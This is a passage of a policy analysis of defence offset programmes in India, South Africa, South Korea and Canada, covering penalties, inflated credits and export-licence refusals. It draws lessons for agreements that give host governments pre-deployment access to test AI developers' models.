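The company pays a penalty of $11.4 million and keeps its technology. A penalty of that size is enough to make it buy Indian parts if they cost only slightly more than others. But if the obligation is to hand over engine technology, the company may well prefer to pay.

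Missed amounts move into later years, so a company can default without its obligation ending. This probably explains how two statements by Ajay Bhatt, then a junior defence minister, can both be true. In April 2022 he told parliament that sellers had defaulted on 21 contracts in the previous five years. In July 2023 he said that no offset obligation had lapsed in the previous five years, according to LatestLY's *No offset obligation lapsed in last 5 years*.

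The ministry can deduct the penalty from what it still owes under the purchase contract, or take it from the bank guarantee for that contract or the seller's performance bond for the offset. It can also ban the company from future defence contracts for up to five years. But the auditor found that the obligation had become "almost optional" because the main contract did not include the offset clause. Under contracts signed before August 2012, the ministry can levy penalties only for the duration of the contract, and ThePrint described long stalemates in which neither side acted.

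### What India levied and what it collected

*In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors* (Baruah, 2020) cites audit figures showing that the ministry levied Rs 659.99 crore in penalties in the six years to 2018 but had recovered only Rs 2.97 crore, or 0.45 per cent, by May 2019. The ministry said it had recovered Rs 57.68 crore, or 8.7 per cent, but the auditor stood by the lower figure. Recovery was low partly because, in most cases, either the Controller General had not told the ministry how much penalty it could charge or the offset wing had not sent the Controller General complete documents.

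Bhatt gave parliament different figures in April 2022. Sellers had failed to perform $2.24 billion of obligations under the 21 contracts in default, and the ministry had levied $43.14 million in penalties on 16 contracts. (Defense News gives $43.5 million.) The penalties equal 1.9 per cent of the missed obligations, but the two figures cover different periods. *India enhances scrutiny of defence offsets* (Grevatt, 2022) reports that the defaults are from the five years to the end of 2021, whereas the penalties go back to the start of the policy in 2005. The penalties levied in those five years therefore can't have exceeded 1.9 per cent of the missed obligations and were probably lower. The full 5 per cent penalty would have been $112 million.

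The minister's total is also hard to reconcile with the auditor's. The auditor's figure of Rs 659.99 crore was about $89 million at the 2020 exchange rate, twice what Bhatt reported for a longer period. Neither explained the difference. The auditor may have counted penalties that the ministry had calculated but not finalised, since Bhatt, as quoted in Millennium Post's *Penalty imposed in 16 defence contracts*, referred to cases in which the procedure was complete.

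The Standing Committee on Defence recorded that by early 2026 the ministry had imposed $94.98 million in penalties on 23 contracts, though some of the penalties were interim. Even if all of these penalties related to the $2.24 billion of defaults, they would equal only 4.2 per cent of that amount. The true percentage could be somewhat higher, because missed amounts move from year to year and the $2.24 billion may count some of them more than once. For the policy as a whole, penalties and obligations can be compared over matching periods. Obligations worth $10.02 billion had fallen due between the start of the policy and January 2026, and the penalties were slightly under 1 per cent of that.

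### The watchlist and the threat of a ban

After the audit, the ministry took a harder line. In late 2021 it threatened to ban one American contractor, and it put 11 other companies on a watchlist for possible penalties (Grevatt, 2021, *India tightens up offset enforcement*). An unnamed ministry official said that without penalties "it will be a free-for-all". Agrawal reported in *Offset Obligations* that some of the companies paid their penalties to get off the list.

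Sellers' reported performance improved. They had claimed credit for 59 per cent of what was due by December 2018. This rose to 82 per cent of $6.83 billion by August 2022, according to NDTV's *Defense Offset Commitment In Last 15 Years Stands At $ 6.83 Billion*, and to between 92 and 94 per cent by January 2026, depending on the official figure used.

The threat of a ban may have contributed to this, since five years without Indian orders would cost a large arms maker far more than a 5 per cent penalty. But the ministry was also making the offsets easier to deliver in these years, and nobody has separated the two effects. The rising percentages also measure what was claimed rather than what was accepted. By January 2026 the ministry had accepted or rejected $7.24 billion of the claims, but it did not tell the committee how much it had accepted, so we can't say how far the 28 per cent of 2018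 has risen.

### The sellers' side

Companies that India had penalised told Defense News that excessive and inflexible rules had delayed their offsets, and that the offset wing lacked expertise and accountability. They spoke anonymously for fear of upsetting the defence ministry. Deepak Sangha, a former executive at MBDA's British arm, said officials would not allow even minor deviations from the guidelines. Ministry officials replied that the process was flexible and that the companies had failed to perform.

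The ministry has since accepted part of the companies' argument. It used to require a seller to name its Indian partners, products and shares of the work when it submitted its technical offer, years before the work began. If a partner dropped out or a product changed, the seller had to request a contract amendment. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Defence that resolving these requests was "a long drawn out procedure" because the earlier rules made no provision for them. Sellers can now give these details after signing the contract, either a year before they carry out the work or when they claim credit for it. They can also change partners on existing contracts.

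In February 2022 the consultancy Insighteon ran a war game on cases in which India had imposed penalties. Participants traced most of the cases to overambitious offset programmes or ambiguous policies. The exercise drew on the judgement of industry specialists, not a review of the actual files, but its finding fits what the ministry admitted. Cowshish also blames administration for much of the backlog, since more than a fifth of the claims sellers had submitted were still awaiting a decision in 2026.

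Slow processing by officials explains why accepted credit lagged behind claims, and rigid rules may explain some of the missed deadlines. Neither explains why sellers planned so little technology transfer, even though the rules gave extra credit for it. Staffing still matters for a host state, which can hardly penalise a developer for late access if its own testers were not ready to use the model. It would also struggle to impose a penalty if the agreement named a model that the developer had since abandoned.

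### Parliament's proposals and the end of new offsets

The Public Accounts Committee reported in July 2026 that about 45 per cent of offset obligations remained unfulfilled as of December 2025. This figure probably has a different denominator from the claims of more than 90 per cent, which would explain why the two seem inconsistent. India's contracts carry a total of $13.2 billion in obligations, and some run until 2033. Dividing the $7.24 billion of processed claims by that total gives 55 per cent, leaving 45 per cent. If the committee calculated its figure this way, it counted work not yet due as unfulfilled and rejected claims as fulfilled. A stricter measure would count only the 20 contracts that sellers had fully completed, which were worth $2.44 billion, less than a fifth of the total.

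The committee found that delays had continued despite the 5 per cent penalty. According to PRS Legislative Research, it recommended adding an indemnity clause and linking the offset to the seller's performance of the main contract, a link the auditor had found missing six years earlier. It also wanted sellers to meet at least half of each obligation through foreign investment or technology transfer. That would stop them from relying entirely on direct purchases, but it would not make them more willing to transfer valuable technology.

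The government had meanwhile been reducing the policy's scope. In 2016 it raised the threshold to Rs 2,000 crore. From August 2019, a company that wanted to postpone work beyond the following year, or that asked for a second postponement, had to accept an additional obligation of 5 per cent a year on the delayed amount. In 2020 the government exempted purchases under agreements between governments, as Janes reported, so a Rafale purchase structured like the 2016 one would no longer carry an offset.

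India had signed no new offset contract for five years when Cowshish wrote in August 2026. The draft procurement rules that the ministry released in February 2026 contain no offset guidelines. However, the ministry told the Public Accounts Committee that offsets would continue in a narrower form, limited largely to advanced technology and investment in aircraft maintenance. It was referring to a "2025" draft, which the February 2026 draft may have replaced.

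ThePrint reported that the February draft would instead require foreign sellers to ensure that 30 per cent of the content of their products was Indian. Because the requirement would apply to the equipment itself, the ministry could object to a shortfall before accepting and paying for the equipment, without waiting years for a separate promise to fall due.

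## South Africa's 1999 arms purchase: inflated credits and hidden costs

India caps its multipliers at four, but in South Africa's 1999 arms purchase, one seller received about $258 of credit for every dollar it put into a project. Governments keep most offset programmes secret, but a public inquiry led South Africa's trade department to disclose both the credits it had awarded and the money behind them. The purchase is therefore an unusually clear example of how a company can meet an obligation with credits that far exceed its actual investment.

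### What the government bought and expected in return

In November 1998 Deputy President Thabo Mbeki announced arms purchases of $5.1 billion, more than twice that year's defence budget. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa Announces Major Arms Purchases*, Mbeki claimed that offsets would create 65,000 jobs, while others in the government complained that basic services needed the money more.

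The government trimmed the order and signed the contracts in December 1999. It bought three submarines and four corvettes (small warships) from German consortia, with combat systems from the French company now called Thales. It also bought 30 helicopters from Agusta of Italy, and 24 Hawk trainers and 28 Gripen fighters from British Aerospace (now BAE Systems) and Saab of Sweden. The price was about R30 billion, or $4.8 billion at the exchange rate the government used.

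The offsets helped to justify the purchase politically. *Offsets in practice* (Holden, 2020) describes official communications plans that centred the announcement on them, to answer critics who thought a country with so much poverty should not be buying fighters. The offsets also made up a third of each bidder's score, alongside technical suitability and loan terms. By 2002, few of the promised heavy industrial projects had appeared, and ministers were calling the offsets merely a "bonus", according to the Mail & Guardian's *ANC downplays arms deal offsets* (2002).

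The government's headline figure of R110 billion in benefits was only a forecast. Jayendra Naidoo, the chief negotiator, later told the Arms Procurement Commission (2016), the public inquiry into the purchase, that some bidders had filled their plans with projects whose potential was inflated. The bidders had committed to no more than R30 billion. Naidoo's team then negotiated binding obligations of about R100 billion, of which R85 billion was for the civilian economy and the rest for the defence industry. To prevent exaggeration, the civilian contracts gave credits only for investment, local sales and exports, at one credit per dollar or euro with no multipliers.

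Soon after the signing, the trade minister, Alec Erwin, let the department use multipliers anyway, and it left the targets unchanged. Paul Jourdan, one of the negotiators, testified that the targets would be easy to reach with multipliers, and that the team would have set them considerably higher if multipliers had been allowed from the start.

### The credits and the money

The commission concluded that the offsets had substantially materialised. In 2019 the High Court of South Africa, in *Corruption Watch and Another v The Arms Procurement Commission and Others*, set aside the commission's findings because the commissioners had not investigated with an open mind. Neither commissioner opposed the case. The figures that officials gave the commission are still useful because the investment figures are unfavourable to the programme, even though the trade department had a strong incentive to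 make it look good.

| Seller | Own investment | Including partners' money | Investment credits | Credit per unit of own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE and Saab | $252m | $665m | $2,012m | 8.0 |
| German frigate consortium | $44m | $173m | $517m | 11.6 |
| Thales | $62m | $140m | $199m | 3.2 |
| Agusta | $60m | $82m | $185m | 3.1 |
| German submarine consortium | €68m | €149m | €961m | 14.2 |

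The contracts required investments of $2.88 billion and €960 million. The sellers put in $418 million and €68 million of their own money, or about 15 and 7 per cent of the required amounts. Including their partners' money, the shares were 37 and 16 per cent. (The department's published totals are lower because they leave out Agusta.) The department still awarded all five sellers at least as much credit as they owed.

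Most of that credit was for sales, which are harder to check. The commission valued the benefit to the civilian economy at R72 billion, of which it labelled R65 billion "sales credits". The head of the trade department first testified that the sales figures left out sales credited in advance, and later that they included "deemed" sales. Holden accepts that some sales took place but considers the data too confused to give a realistic total.

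The job figures are even less reliable. The department counted 12,965 new jobs and 12,541 saved ones. It then doubled the number of new jobs to estimate 25,930 indirect ones, for a total of 51,436. The contracts did not require sellers to report jobs, so when a seller gave no number, officials took a forecast from its business plan and counted those jobs as created.

### Multipliers and credit in advance

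The department used multipliers in what it called package deals. It picked a project that investors were avoiding and negotiated generous credit with a seller willing to fund the project. It often awarded credit upfront for future sales.

The largest package concerned a loss-making aircraft parts business owned by the state arms company Denel. Saab became a part-owner and agreed to manage the turnaround. Holden gives the figures:

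- Saab invested $6.6 million.
- It and BAE received $600 million of investment credit, $900 million for sales in advance and $204 million for calculated sales, or about $1.7 billion in all.
- $1,704 million ÷ $6.6 million is about 258. (Holden prints a multiplier of 192, which does not follow from these figures.)

Under the contract's rule, $6.6 million would have met less than a thousandth of the two companies' $7.2 billion obligation, but under the package deal it met almost a quarter. At that rate, $28 million would have met the whole obligation. The business did not become more profitable, and the management agreement ended after three years, but the companies kept the credits because the department had made them irrevocable.

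Thales received $171 million of credit for a $4 million grant to Evertrade, a company with a new method of treating medical waste. Authorities later found needles and amputated limbs in plastic bags outside its premises, and by the end of 2004 it had stopped operating. Holden counts seven failed projects, including these two. Together, the seven received just under $3 billion of credit, or 35 per cent of all the credit awarded in dollars.

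Officials told the Arms Procurement Commission that multipliers drew money into poor regions and risky industries that the market would not fund. They also said they awarded advance credit only after a seller had invested, and checked the resulting sales before releasing the seller's financial guarantee. But waiting for the investment does not protect against a project that fails later, and checking sales afterward is hard to reconcile with irrevocable credits. The department's internal auditors found that it had no framework for deciding how much extra credit a package deserved.

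### Credit for business that would have happened anyway

Saab also paid for an advertising campaign that ran in Sweden from 2002 to 2003 to attract tourists to South Africa. The department credited Saab with the whole increase in Scandinavian visitors up to 2011, a period that included the 2010 football World Cup.

Officials assumed that each visitor stayed 17 days and spent $150 a day, or $2,550 each. They counted about 244,000 extra visitors, which gives $622 million, close to the $627 million credit Saab received. Nobody tried to find out how many of those visitors had seen the advertisements. If the campaign had persuaded one in ten of them to come, the credit should have been about $62 million.

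A looser rule applied to shared investments. A former official testified that a seller normally had to contribute at least 10 per cent of a project to receive credit for all of the project's investment and sales. A seller that put $1 million into a $10 million factory with $50 million in sales would earn $60 million of credit without any multiplier. The seller was supposed to show that the project would not have started without its money, but its partners had little reason to dispute the claim. The Mail & Guardian also reported that sellers had claimed credit for materials that South Africa would have exported anyway.

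### Easier projects and old credits

The contracts fixed the total credit each seller owed but let sellers replace one project with another if the department approved. This was reasonable, since some projects were bound to fall through over seven or eleven years. But it also let a bidder win a contract by proposing an ambitious project, then meet its obligation with an easy one.

The submarine contest shows how much this could matter. The German consortium's bid promised investments of $988 million, against $159 million in the Italian bid and $44 million in the French one. The Germans won, and with their partners they eventually invested €149 million, or about $179 million at the lower of the department's two exchange rates, close to what the Italians had offered. The Italians might also have fallen short, but the scoring rewarded the size of a promise that the winner did not have to keep.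 Holden reports that the government had already received advice that two steel mills, the central projects in two of the winning bids, were not viable.

Sellers can also meet part of an obligation with banked credits, though the evidence for this comes from other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes these as credits that a foreign government gives an American company for work it did there earlier. A seller that owes $500 million and has banked $200 million in credits needs only $300 million of new activity, but the minister can still announce $500 million. Where the rules let companies transfer credits, a seller could also buy another company's surplus. Holden's account of the South African purchase mentions neither practice.

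### What South Africa may have paid for the offsets

Erwin defended the relaxed rules partly on grounds of price. He told the commission that if the department pushed too hard, a seller would recover its costs by charging more over the life of the equipment.

Belgium's experience suggested a premium of as much as 20 to 30 per cent, but Naidoo's team compared South Africa's prices with those of similar equipment elsewhere and found no sign of one. Naidoo conceded that differences in specification limited the comparison. It could also miss a premium if sellers raised their prices for all the many countries that demand offsets, because the going rate would already include it. The comparison took place before signing, so it could not detect higher maintenance charges later, which were Erwin's concern.

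The true premium is unknown, but a premium of about 10 per cent would have meant that South Africa had in effect funded all of the sellers' own civilian investment. That investment came to about $487 million at the government's 1999 exchange rates, and 10 per cent of $4.8 billion is $480 million. This comparison leaves out any extra sales and the defence offsets, so it isn't a full account of costs and benefits.

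Sellers can also add the cost of penalties to their prices. Finnish officials advised Jourdan to threaten to blacklist defaulting companies and their subsidiaries, because sellers had probably already included the cost of the usual 5 per cent performance guarantee in their prices. South Africa instead raised the guarantee to 10 per cent, except for the corvettes.

The scheme also added administrative work, since officials had to approve business plans, check invoices and review each seller every six months for seven years or more. Naidoo's team had wanted simple rules because it expected a complicated scheme to overburden the department and make public oversight harder.

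Offsets may also have led the government to choose worse equipment. According to Holden, several winning bids were neither the most technically suitable nor the best value, and won because of their offsets. Jourdan had heard that better civilian projects "swung it" for the Hawk over an Italian trainer aircraft. Erwin denied that the government had used offsets to justify buying equipment.

Finally, offsets create opportunities for bribery. A seller has a legitimate reason to pay local companies, and officials help decide which projects earn credit and how much. The committee that approved South Africa's civilian projects usually did not check who the local companies' directors were, so it could easily have missed a company that belonged to an official's relative.

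Bribery allegations have surrounded the purchase from the start. The High Court judgment quotes a 1998 memorandum in which an executive of the frigate consortium recorded an agreement to pay $3 million to the defence department's chief of acquisitions, and a group he represented, if the consortium's bid succeeded. A witness for ThyssenKrupp's shipbuilding arm denied that the consortium had made or authorised any such payment, and said German prosecutors had closed their investigation without charges. The court did not rule on whether the allegation was true. Even if it was, such a bribe does not require an offset, so it can't show how much the offsets added to the risk of bribery.

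### The case for the offsets

Erwin mainly argued that South Africa attracted little foreign investment in 1999 and needed to modernise its economy. He said that holding sellers to three narrow measures would have slowed the search for projects without necessarily helping the country. But he conceded at the inquiry that the policy "was not a total success", according to Corruption Watch's *Belief in offsets was naive*.

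Some projects did last. Saab said in 2012 that its surviving projects employed 1,100 people and turned over R1.1 billion a year. AgustaWestland bought more than €5 million worth of products from South African aerospace companies in 2014, years after meeting its obligation.

The defence offsets have a better record than the civilian ones. Armscor, the state arms-buying agency, ran them separately and used no multipliers. By the end of 2013 it had approved R13.6 billion of the R14.6 billion due. The missile supplier MBDA, which India later penalised, fell behind, and Armscor gave it seven more years. Much of the work consisted of orders placed with existing South African arms companies, and Armscor knew the industry well enough to check these fairly easily. *Development in Adversity*, by van Dyk, Haines and Wood, credits the programme with slowing the industry's decline and preserving some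 58,000 jobs. That figure should be treated with caution because the paper also claims that the programme tripled gross national product, which purchases of this size could not have done. Armscor's own survey of the local companies found 11,916 jobs created or retained, though about a fifth of the companies did not reply.

### The same devices in a testing agreement

Suppose a host state gives a developer a site and a grid connection, and the developer promises to let government testers examine four unreleased models each year. At the end of the first year, the developer reports four tests.

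| Test claimed | What the state gained |
|---|---|
| A small model for phones | Little information about the developer's most capable system |
| The flagship model, three days before launch | Results from ready-made tests, too late to change much |
| A model the testers had already arranged to examine | Nothing it would have lacked without the agreement |
| An extra test carried over from last year | Nothing new |

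The government can announce that the developer complied fully, though it gained only three hurried days with the flagship, the model that mattered. Testing the phone model is an easier project substituted for a harder one. The flagship test resembles a package deal, because the developer earned credit for handing over the model even if the testers had no time to learn anything. The test that was already arranged would have happened anyway, like the Scandinavian holidays, and the carried-over test is a banked credit.

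A state could add multipliers to the agreement with good intentions. If it wants its officials trained and counts a workshop as three tests, a developer can meet most of the year's obligation through workshops, without showing anyone an unreleased model. A version of South Africa's 10 per cent rule would let a developer fund a small part of a university's safety study and claim credit for all of it. If the obligation falls on a data centre operator that rents space to several developers, the operator could use one tenant's surplus tests to cover for another that refuses to take part.

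The same hidden costs can arise when governments trade infrastructure incentives for model testing. A developer could recover the cost of testing by charging the host's ministries more for software licences. A host that scores bids on their testing promises might choose a company that promises a lot but has a poor building plan. And if officials can decide case by case what counts as a test, or which local firm is paid to help with one, companies have a reason to seek their favour.

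Holden thinks it highly likely that South African officials came under informal pressure to award as much credit as possible, because failed offsets would have embarrassed the government. A ministry that has announced a data centre in return for safety testing would have the same reason to accept a weak test. South Africans could eventually compare the credits with the money because the trade department had kept both figures. For model access, the equivalent record would show which model the testers received, when they received it, how long they had it, whether its safeguards were off, and whether they had planned the test before it arrived.

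## South Korea's F-35 purchase: when the seller's government says no

In India and South Africa, sellers mostly fell short on promises they could have kept. In South Korea, the American arms company Lockheed Martin offered technology that it could transfer only with a US government licence, and in 2015 the government refused to license part of it. The deal also included a satellite, which no government blocked, but Lockheed stopped work on it when it turned out to cost more than expected.

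South Korea first sought 60 fighters. In 2013 Boeing's F-15 Silent Eagle became the preferred bid because it was the only one within budget, according to Defense News' *South Korea's F-35 purchase under probe* (2018). Retired air force generals objected that the F-15 would give South Korea no clear advantage over the North. The government restarted the competition, put more weight on stealth and cut the order to 40, which left Lockheed's F-35A as effectively the only candidate. The two countries announced the sale in September 2014, at about 7.3 trillion won ($6.4 billion).

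Lockheed's offset had three parts. The values come from Yang, in *Offset Trade Benefits Decreased During Weapon Procurement*.

| Part of the offset | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Military communications satellite | $2.1bn | Launched in 2020, about two years late |
| Technology for South Korea's own fighter | $1.4bn | Washington refused four of 25 technologies |
| Purchases from small Korean companies | $300m | 26.9 per cent complete in 2024 |

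Together they came to $3.8 billion, or about 60 per cent of the price of the aircraft.

### What Lockheed promised

South Korea wanted the technology for the KF-X (now the KF-21), a twin-engine fighter that it planned to build itself. It asked for 25 technologies, and the argument was over four of them, which it needed to build and integrate these systems:

- an active electronically scanned array (AESA) radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many targets at once
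- an infrared search-and-track system, which finds other aircraft by their heat
- an electro-optical targeting pod, which uses cameras and lasers to aim weapons
- a radio-frequency jammer, which disrupts enemy radar

Accounts of what Lockheed promised differ. The New York Times' *South Korea Replaces Top Security Adviser Over Fighter Jet Program* (2015) reports that when the deal was signed, South Korea's arms-buying agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), announced that Lockheed had agreed to transfer crucial technology. According to Defense News' *Tech transfer hobbles South Korea's fighter program* (2015), Lockheed offered 21 technologies and agreed only to consult the US government about the other four. Shin, a Korea Herald reporter, wrote that Lockheed had made all 25 conditional on the State Department's approval.

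These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because American law required an export licence for the 21 technologies as well as the four. Lockheed could transfer none of them without Washington's consent, whatever it had signed. The accounts do disagree about whether Lockheed had promised the four at all. The Korea Herald's *Park shakes up foreign affairs team over failed tech transfer* reported that the contract never guaranteed their delivery, and that the South Korean government had not made this public until the dispute began.

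If Defense News is right, Lockheed kept its promise on the four technologies, which was only to ask the U.S. government to approve their transfer. "We tried but failed," a company official said, adding that no F-35 buyer receives the AESA radar technology.

Seoul had another option. The European consortium behind the Eurofighter had promised more generous transfers, but South Korea preferred the stealthier aircraft.

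### The refusal and the dispute in Seoul

Washington refused to transfer the four technologies in April 2015, citing its International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In June, DAPA told Ju Chul-ki, the president's secretary for foreign affairs and security, about the refusal. According to The Korea Herald, President Park Geun-hye did not hear of it, and the refusal became public only when an opposition lawmaker raised it during a parliamentary audit.

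The president's office began an investigation amid allegations that DAPA had lied about the contract to help Lockheed win. Jun (2015) reported in *NSO chief may face probe over F-35 deal* that the investigation might extend to Kim Kwan-jin, the national security chief, who had headed the panel that chose the F-35 when he was defence minister.

In October the defence minister, Han Min-koo, went to Washington with the president and asked the US defence secretary, Ash Carter, to reconsider. Carter had repeated the refusal in a letter delivered the day before, and he refused again in person. Opposition politicians called the trip a "diplomacy of humiliation", and the president replaced Ju a few days later. The two governments set up a working group on defence technology. At a joint press briefing in Seoul (2015), a Korean reporter asked Carter whether the group might release the four technologies.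 Carter said that American law limited what the United States could share and that the group could not change the law.

DAPA had said that Washington would approve all of the other 21 technologies, but the State Department then hinted at a delay. South Korea sent a delegation of defence, foreign ministry and procurement officials, and on 30 November the United States issued a licence. It covered the 21 technologies in principle but left out some sub-technologies in six of them, as Shin reported in December. A DAPA official apologised for being "overly optimistic". The State Department said that Lockheed had the approvals it needed to begin and that it expected to amend the licences as the programme developed, according to The Korea Times' *State Department* (2015).

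After committing to buy the F-35, South Korea waited more than a year to learn which parts of the technology offer it would receive.

### A Korean radar and a later fighter

The Defence Ministry said it would develop the missing technology with help from Europe or Israel. Experts quoted by Shin doubted that many countries would share AESA radar expertise with a future export competitor. The state-run Agency for Defense Development set out to build its own radar, with a first prototype due in late 2020, according to FlightGlobal.

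South Korea had reason to be wary of buying American radars, although doing so would have been simpler. Lockheed had helped it develop an earlier jet, the T-50 trainer, which contains protected American technology, so South Korea needs US permission to export the jet or fit it with a European radar. A Korean radar removes one such restriction from the KF-21, though the aircraft still relies on other American technology.

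The dispute delayed the programme by about a year. Kim (2015) reported in *KF-X contract signed, but doubts linger* that officials had moved the date for completing development from 2025 to June 2026 because of it. The budget barely changed, from 18.1 trillion won in October 2015 to slightly over 18 trillion when DAPA signed the development contract that December. But the agency still had most of the radar work to do, so those totals are weak evidence of what the refusal eventually cost.

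The KF-21 program survived, and by June 2025 DAPA had signed production contracts for 40 aircraft, due by 2028, according to Asia Economy's *Air Force Signs Contract to Acquire 40 KF-21 Fighter Jets*. One of the contractors was Hanwha Systems, which makes the radar.

South Korean researchers had already made some progress on all four technologies before the refusal, and the government said it had planned the programme with a possible refusal in mind. The refusal did not create the country's radar industry by itself, but it ruled out the easier option and made the domestic work urgent.

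### The satellite and the waived penalty

Lockheed was supposed to deliver the communications satellite in the first half of 2018. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Lockheed Martin cost South Korea $25m in defense spending after long delay* (2016), Lockheed told DAPA in September 2015 that the satellite would cost far more than estimated, and after the project stopped it asked South Korea to pay the excess. Talks resumed only a year later, with the US government's help.

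The original budget may have been much smaller than the credit. Yang reported in *Will Lockheed Martin's F-35, Which Betrayed Us, Be Purchased Additionaly?* that Lockheed was to pay Airbus about 400 billion won (about $350 million at the time) for its part in the project. That is a sixth of the $2.1 billion credit.

In November 2016 DAPA's committee agreed to restart the project on condition that nobody would be liable for the delay. DAPA's spokesman put Lockheed's liability at about $25 million, and a ruling party lawmaker, Woo Sang-ho, later put it at $28 million. Both figures are less than 1.5 per cent of the satellite's offset value. DAPA said it had waived the money in the national interest and because it urgently needed the satellite. A government that badly wants what a seller has promised may well waive the penalty for delay to get it.

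Woo alleged that South Korea gave up much more than the penalty. Under the original terms, it would pay about $120 million for each F-35 and get money back if the price fell. In 2016 DAPA agreed with the US government to fix the price at about $120 million. By March 2018 each aircraft cost $94 million. Woo said DAPA had let Lockheed keep the difference, and Yang reported the money was to help pay for the satellite.

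A difference of $26 million per aircraft would total $1.04 billion for 40 aircraft. The true amount could be quite different, because the aircraft came from several production batches with different prices. DAPA confirmed that it had fixed the price but would not discuss the rest of the contract. Lockheed said the price was a matter for the two governments. If the allegation is right, South Korea paid for a satellite that it was supposed to receive as a side benefit of buying the aircraft.

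The state auditor concluded in 2019 that DAPA had broken some of the rules when it negotiated the offset. The auditor gave no details, citing confidentiality, as Grevatt reported in *South Korea's F-35 offset programme under fire*. Airbus built the satellite under contract to Lockheed, and SpaceX launched it in July 2020.

### Why Lockheed had little to fear

South Korean law exempts a supplier from liquidated damages when certain events cause a delay. According to Yang, in *Large Helicopter Procurement Project Launched... Warning on Overseas Companies' 'Meoktwi Contracts'*, these include natural disasters, strikes, wars in the exporting country and government policies. A refused export licence seems to count as a government policy. A supplier's misjudgement of its own costs does not obviously fit any of these categories, which is why critics said DAPA had favoured Lockheed in the satellite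 case.

South Korea would have had difficulty suing in the United States. It bought the F-35s through Foreign Military Sales, a programme in which the foreign buyer contracts with the US government instead of the manufacturer. In 2018 an American appeals court considered another such purchase, in which South Korea said BAE Systems had broken a side agreement to use its best efforts to negotiate a good price. According to the law firm Covington (2018), the court held that a foreign government could not sue an American contractor in that setting, at least in US courts. The case did not concern an offset, but an offset on such a sale is also a separate agreement with the contractor.

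DAPA has a tougher rule for late work than India's 5 per cent penalty. If a seller needs an extra year, the unfinished part of its obligation grows by 20 per cent, and by another 10 per cent for each further year. Lockheed still owed about $219 million of purchases from small companies in 2024, so a first extension would add about $44 million, in credit rather than cash. The increase matters only if DAPA eventually makes the seller deliver. In September 2024, 14 foreign suppliers had passed their deadlines without finishing, according to Asia Economy's *Overseas Defense Companies Not Keeping Promises* (2024).

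The sellers blame the rules and the Korean suppliers. In *"Let's Sell First"... Overseas Defense Companies Showing Poor Offset Trade Compliance*, Yang reports that an official at a foreign defence company said DAPA gave no credit for civil aircraft parts bought in South Korea, and that small Korean companies lacked the expertise to compete. The ministry responsible for small companies had recommended 246 products from 73 of them, and Lockheed bought 30 products from 12 companies.

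South Korea could not credibly threaten to stop buying from Lockheed, because it wanted more F-35s. It ordered another 20 in 2023 for about 3.75 trillion won. DAPA could have asked for offsets worth 30 per cent of that, but asked for none. Its head, Eom Dong-hwan, told parliament that, given the record with Lockheed, the practical benefits of offsets were "not significant".

### When a developer needs its government's permission

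A developer's promise of pre-deployment access can depend on its home government in the same way. In 2026, for example, the US government asked for models to be withheld from British testers. If an agreement only requires the developer to seek any approval it needs, the developer can comply by sending one letter, and the host's testers may still get no access.

A contract cannot sensibly require a company to break its home country's law, but it can keep the host from bearing the whole loss if the company's government refuses permission. South Korea paid full price for its aircraft because the agreements did not tie the price to the transfer of the four technologies. A host state could withhold part of the power supply until the developer has its licence, or require the developer to provide something of similar value if it never gets one.

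The home government is not always an obstacle. The United States licensed most of what South Korea asked for after the two governments talked, and it helped restart the satellite project. Its refusal was also predictable, because no other F-35 customer had received the radar technology. A host state can similarly predict what access a developer's government is likely to allow by checking what it has already allowed other countries' testers.

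Sellers do sometimes transfer technology, though in India they mostly avoided it. Airbus, which sold South Korea four refuelling aircraft, had completed 92.6 per cent of its promised technology transfer by 2022 but only 10 per cent of its promised purchases from small companies. The technology was worth $84 million and the purchases $536 million, so the technology transfer may simply have been cheaper to complete.

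South Korea's best response to the refusal was to build its own radar, but a host state would find that response the hardest to copy. A Korean radar can do the job of an American one, whereas if a developer's government bars outside testers from an unreleased model, the host can't learn whether that model is dangerous by building and testing one of its own.

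## Canada's industrial benefits policy: high compliance and what it counts

Canada's government reported no case between 2008 and 2013 in which a seller had failed to meet its obligations, whereas India collected little of what it charged its arms sellers and South Korea waived a penalty to get its satellite. The finding comes from the *Evaluation of the Industrial and Regional Benefits Policy* (2014), which a consultancy carried out for Industry Canada, the department then in charge of the policy. At the time, 40 companies held 72 contracts that required almost C$25 billion of business in Canada.

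This is the strongest evidence so far that a government can get sellers to keep side promises. But the figures measure business done in Canada. By late 2024, officials still could not show how much of that business the policy had caused or how much the policy had added to the price of the equipment.

### From the bid to the final credit

Since the mid-1970s, Canada has asked companies that win arms contracts to do business in the country in return. Its current rules, the Industrial and Technological Benefits policy, date from 2014. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Projects and obligations* states that they apply to defence and coast guard purchases above C$100 million that are exempt from trade agreements, and that officials consider applying them to purchases between C$25 million and C$100 million. The winning company must do business in Canada equal to the full contract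 price, whereas India asked for at least 30 per cent.

Companies make their promises while competing for the contract. Under the previous policy, a bidder's industrial plan only had to pass. Now officials score it alongside price and technical quality, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits* (2024) puts its usual weight at about 10 per cent of the total. Penney and Kho's *Politique des retombées industrielles et technologiques* (2022), an analysis for the Parliamentary Budget Officer, notes that the weight was 20 per cent in the competition to replace Canada's fighters. The winner's promises become terms of its contract, but it can settle the remaining details later. The Government of Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) Terms and Conditions* (2016), a template for these contracts, suggests that a company identify 60 per cent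 of its activities within a year and the rest within three.

Officials must approve each activity before it earns credit, and they apply two tests of additionality. First, the company must show that it undertook the activity at least partly because of its obligations to Canada, and explain the steps that led to the decision. Second, the work must be new. If the company already buys from a Canadian supplier, it earns credit only for purchases above its average for the previous three years. A company that averaged C$10 million of parts a year and now buys C$14 million would earn C$4 million in credit.

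South Africa had no comparable baseline when it credited Saab with every extra Scandinavian tourist, but Canada's baseline rule has large exceptions. It does not cover work on the equipment Canada is buying, parts the company will put to a different use, or a supplier the company has chosen again through a competition. In any of those cases, the same purchases could earn the full C$14 million.

Each year the company reports what it has done, with a certificate signed by its senior comptroller. Officials can inspect invoices and proof of payment, and they treat any work they cannot verify as not done. Only the Canadian share of a product's value counts.

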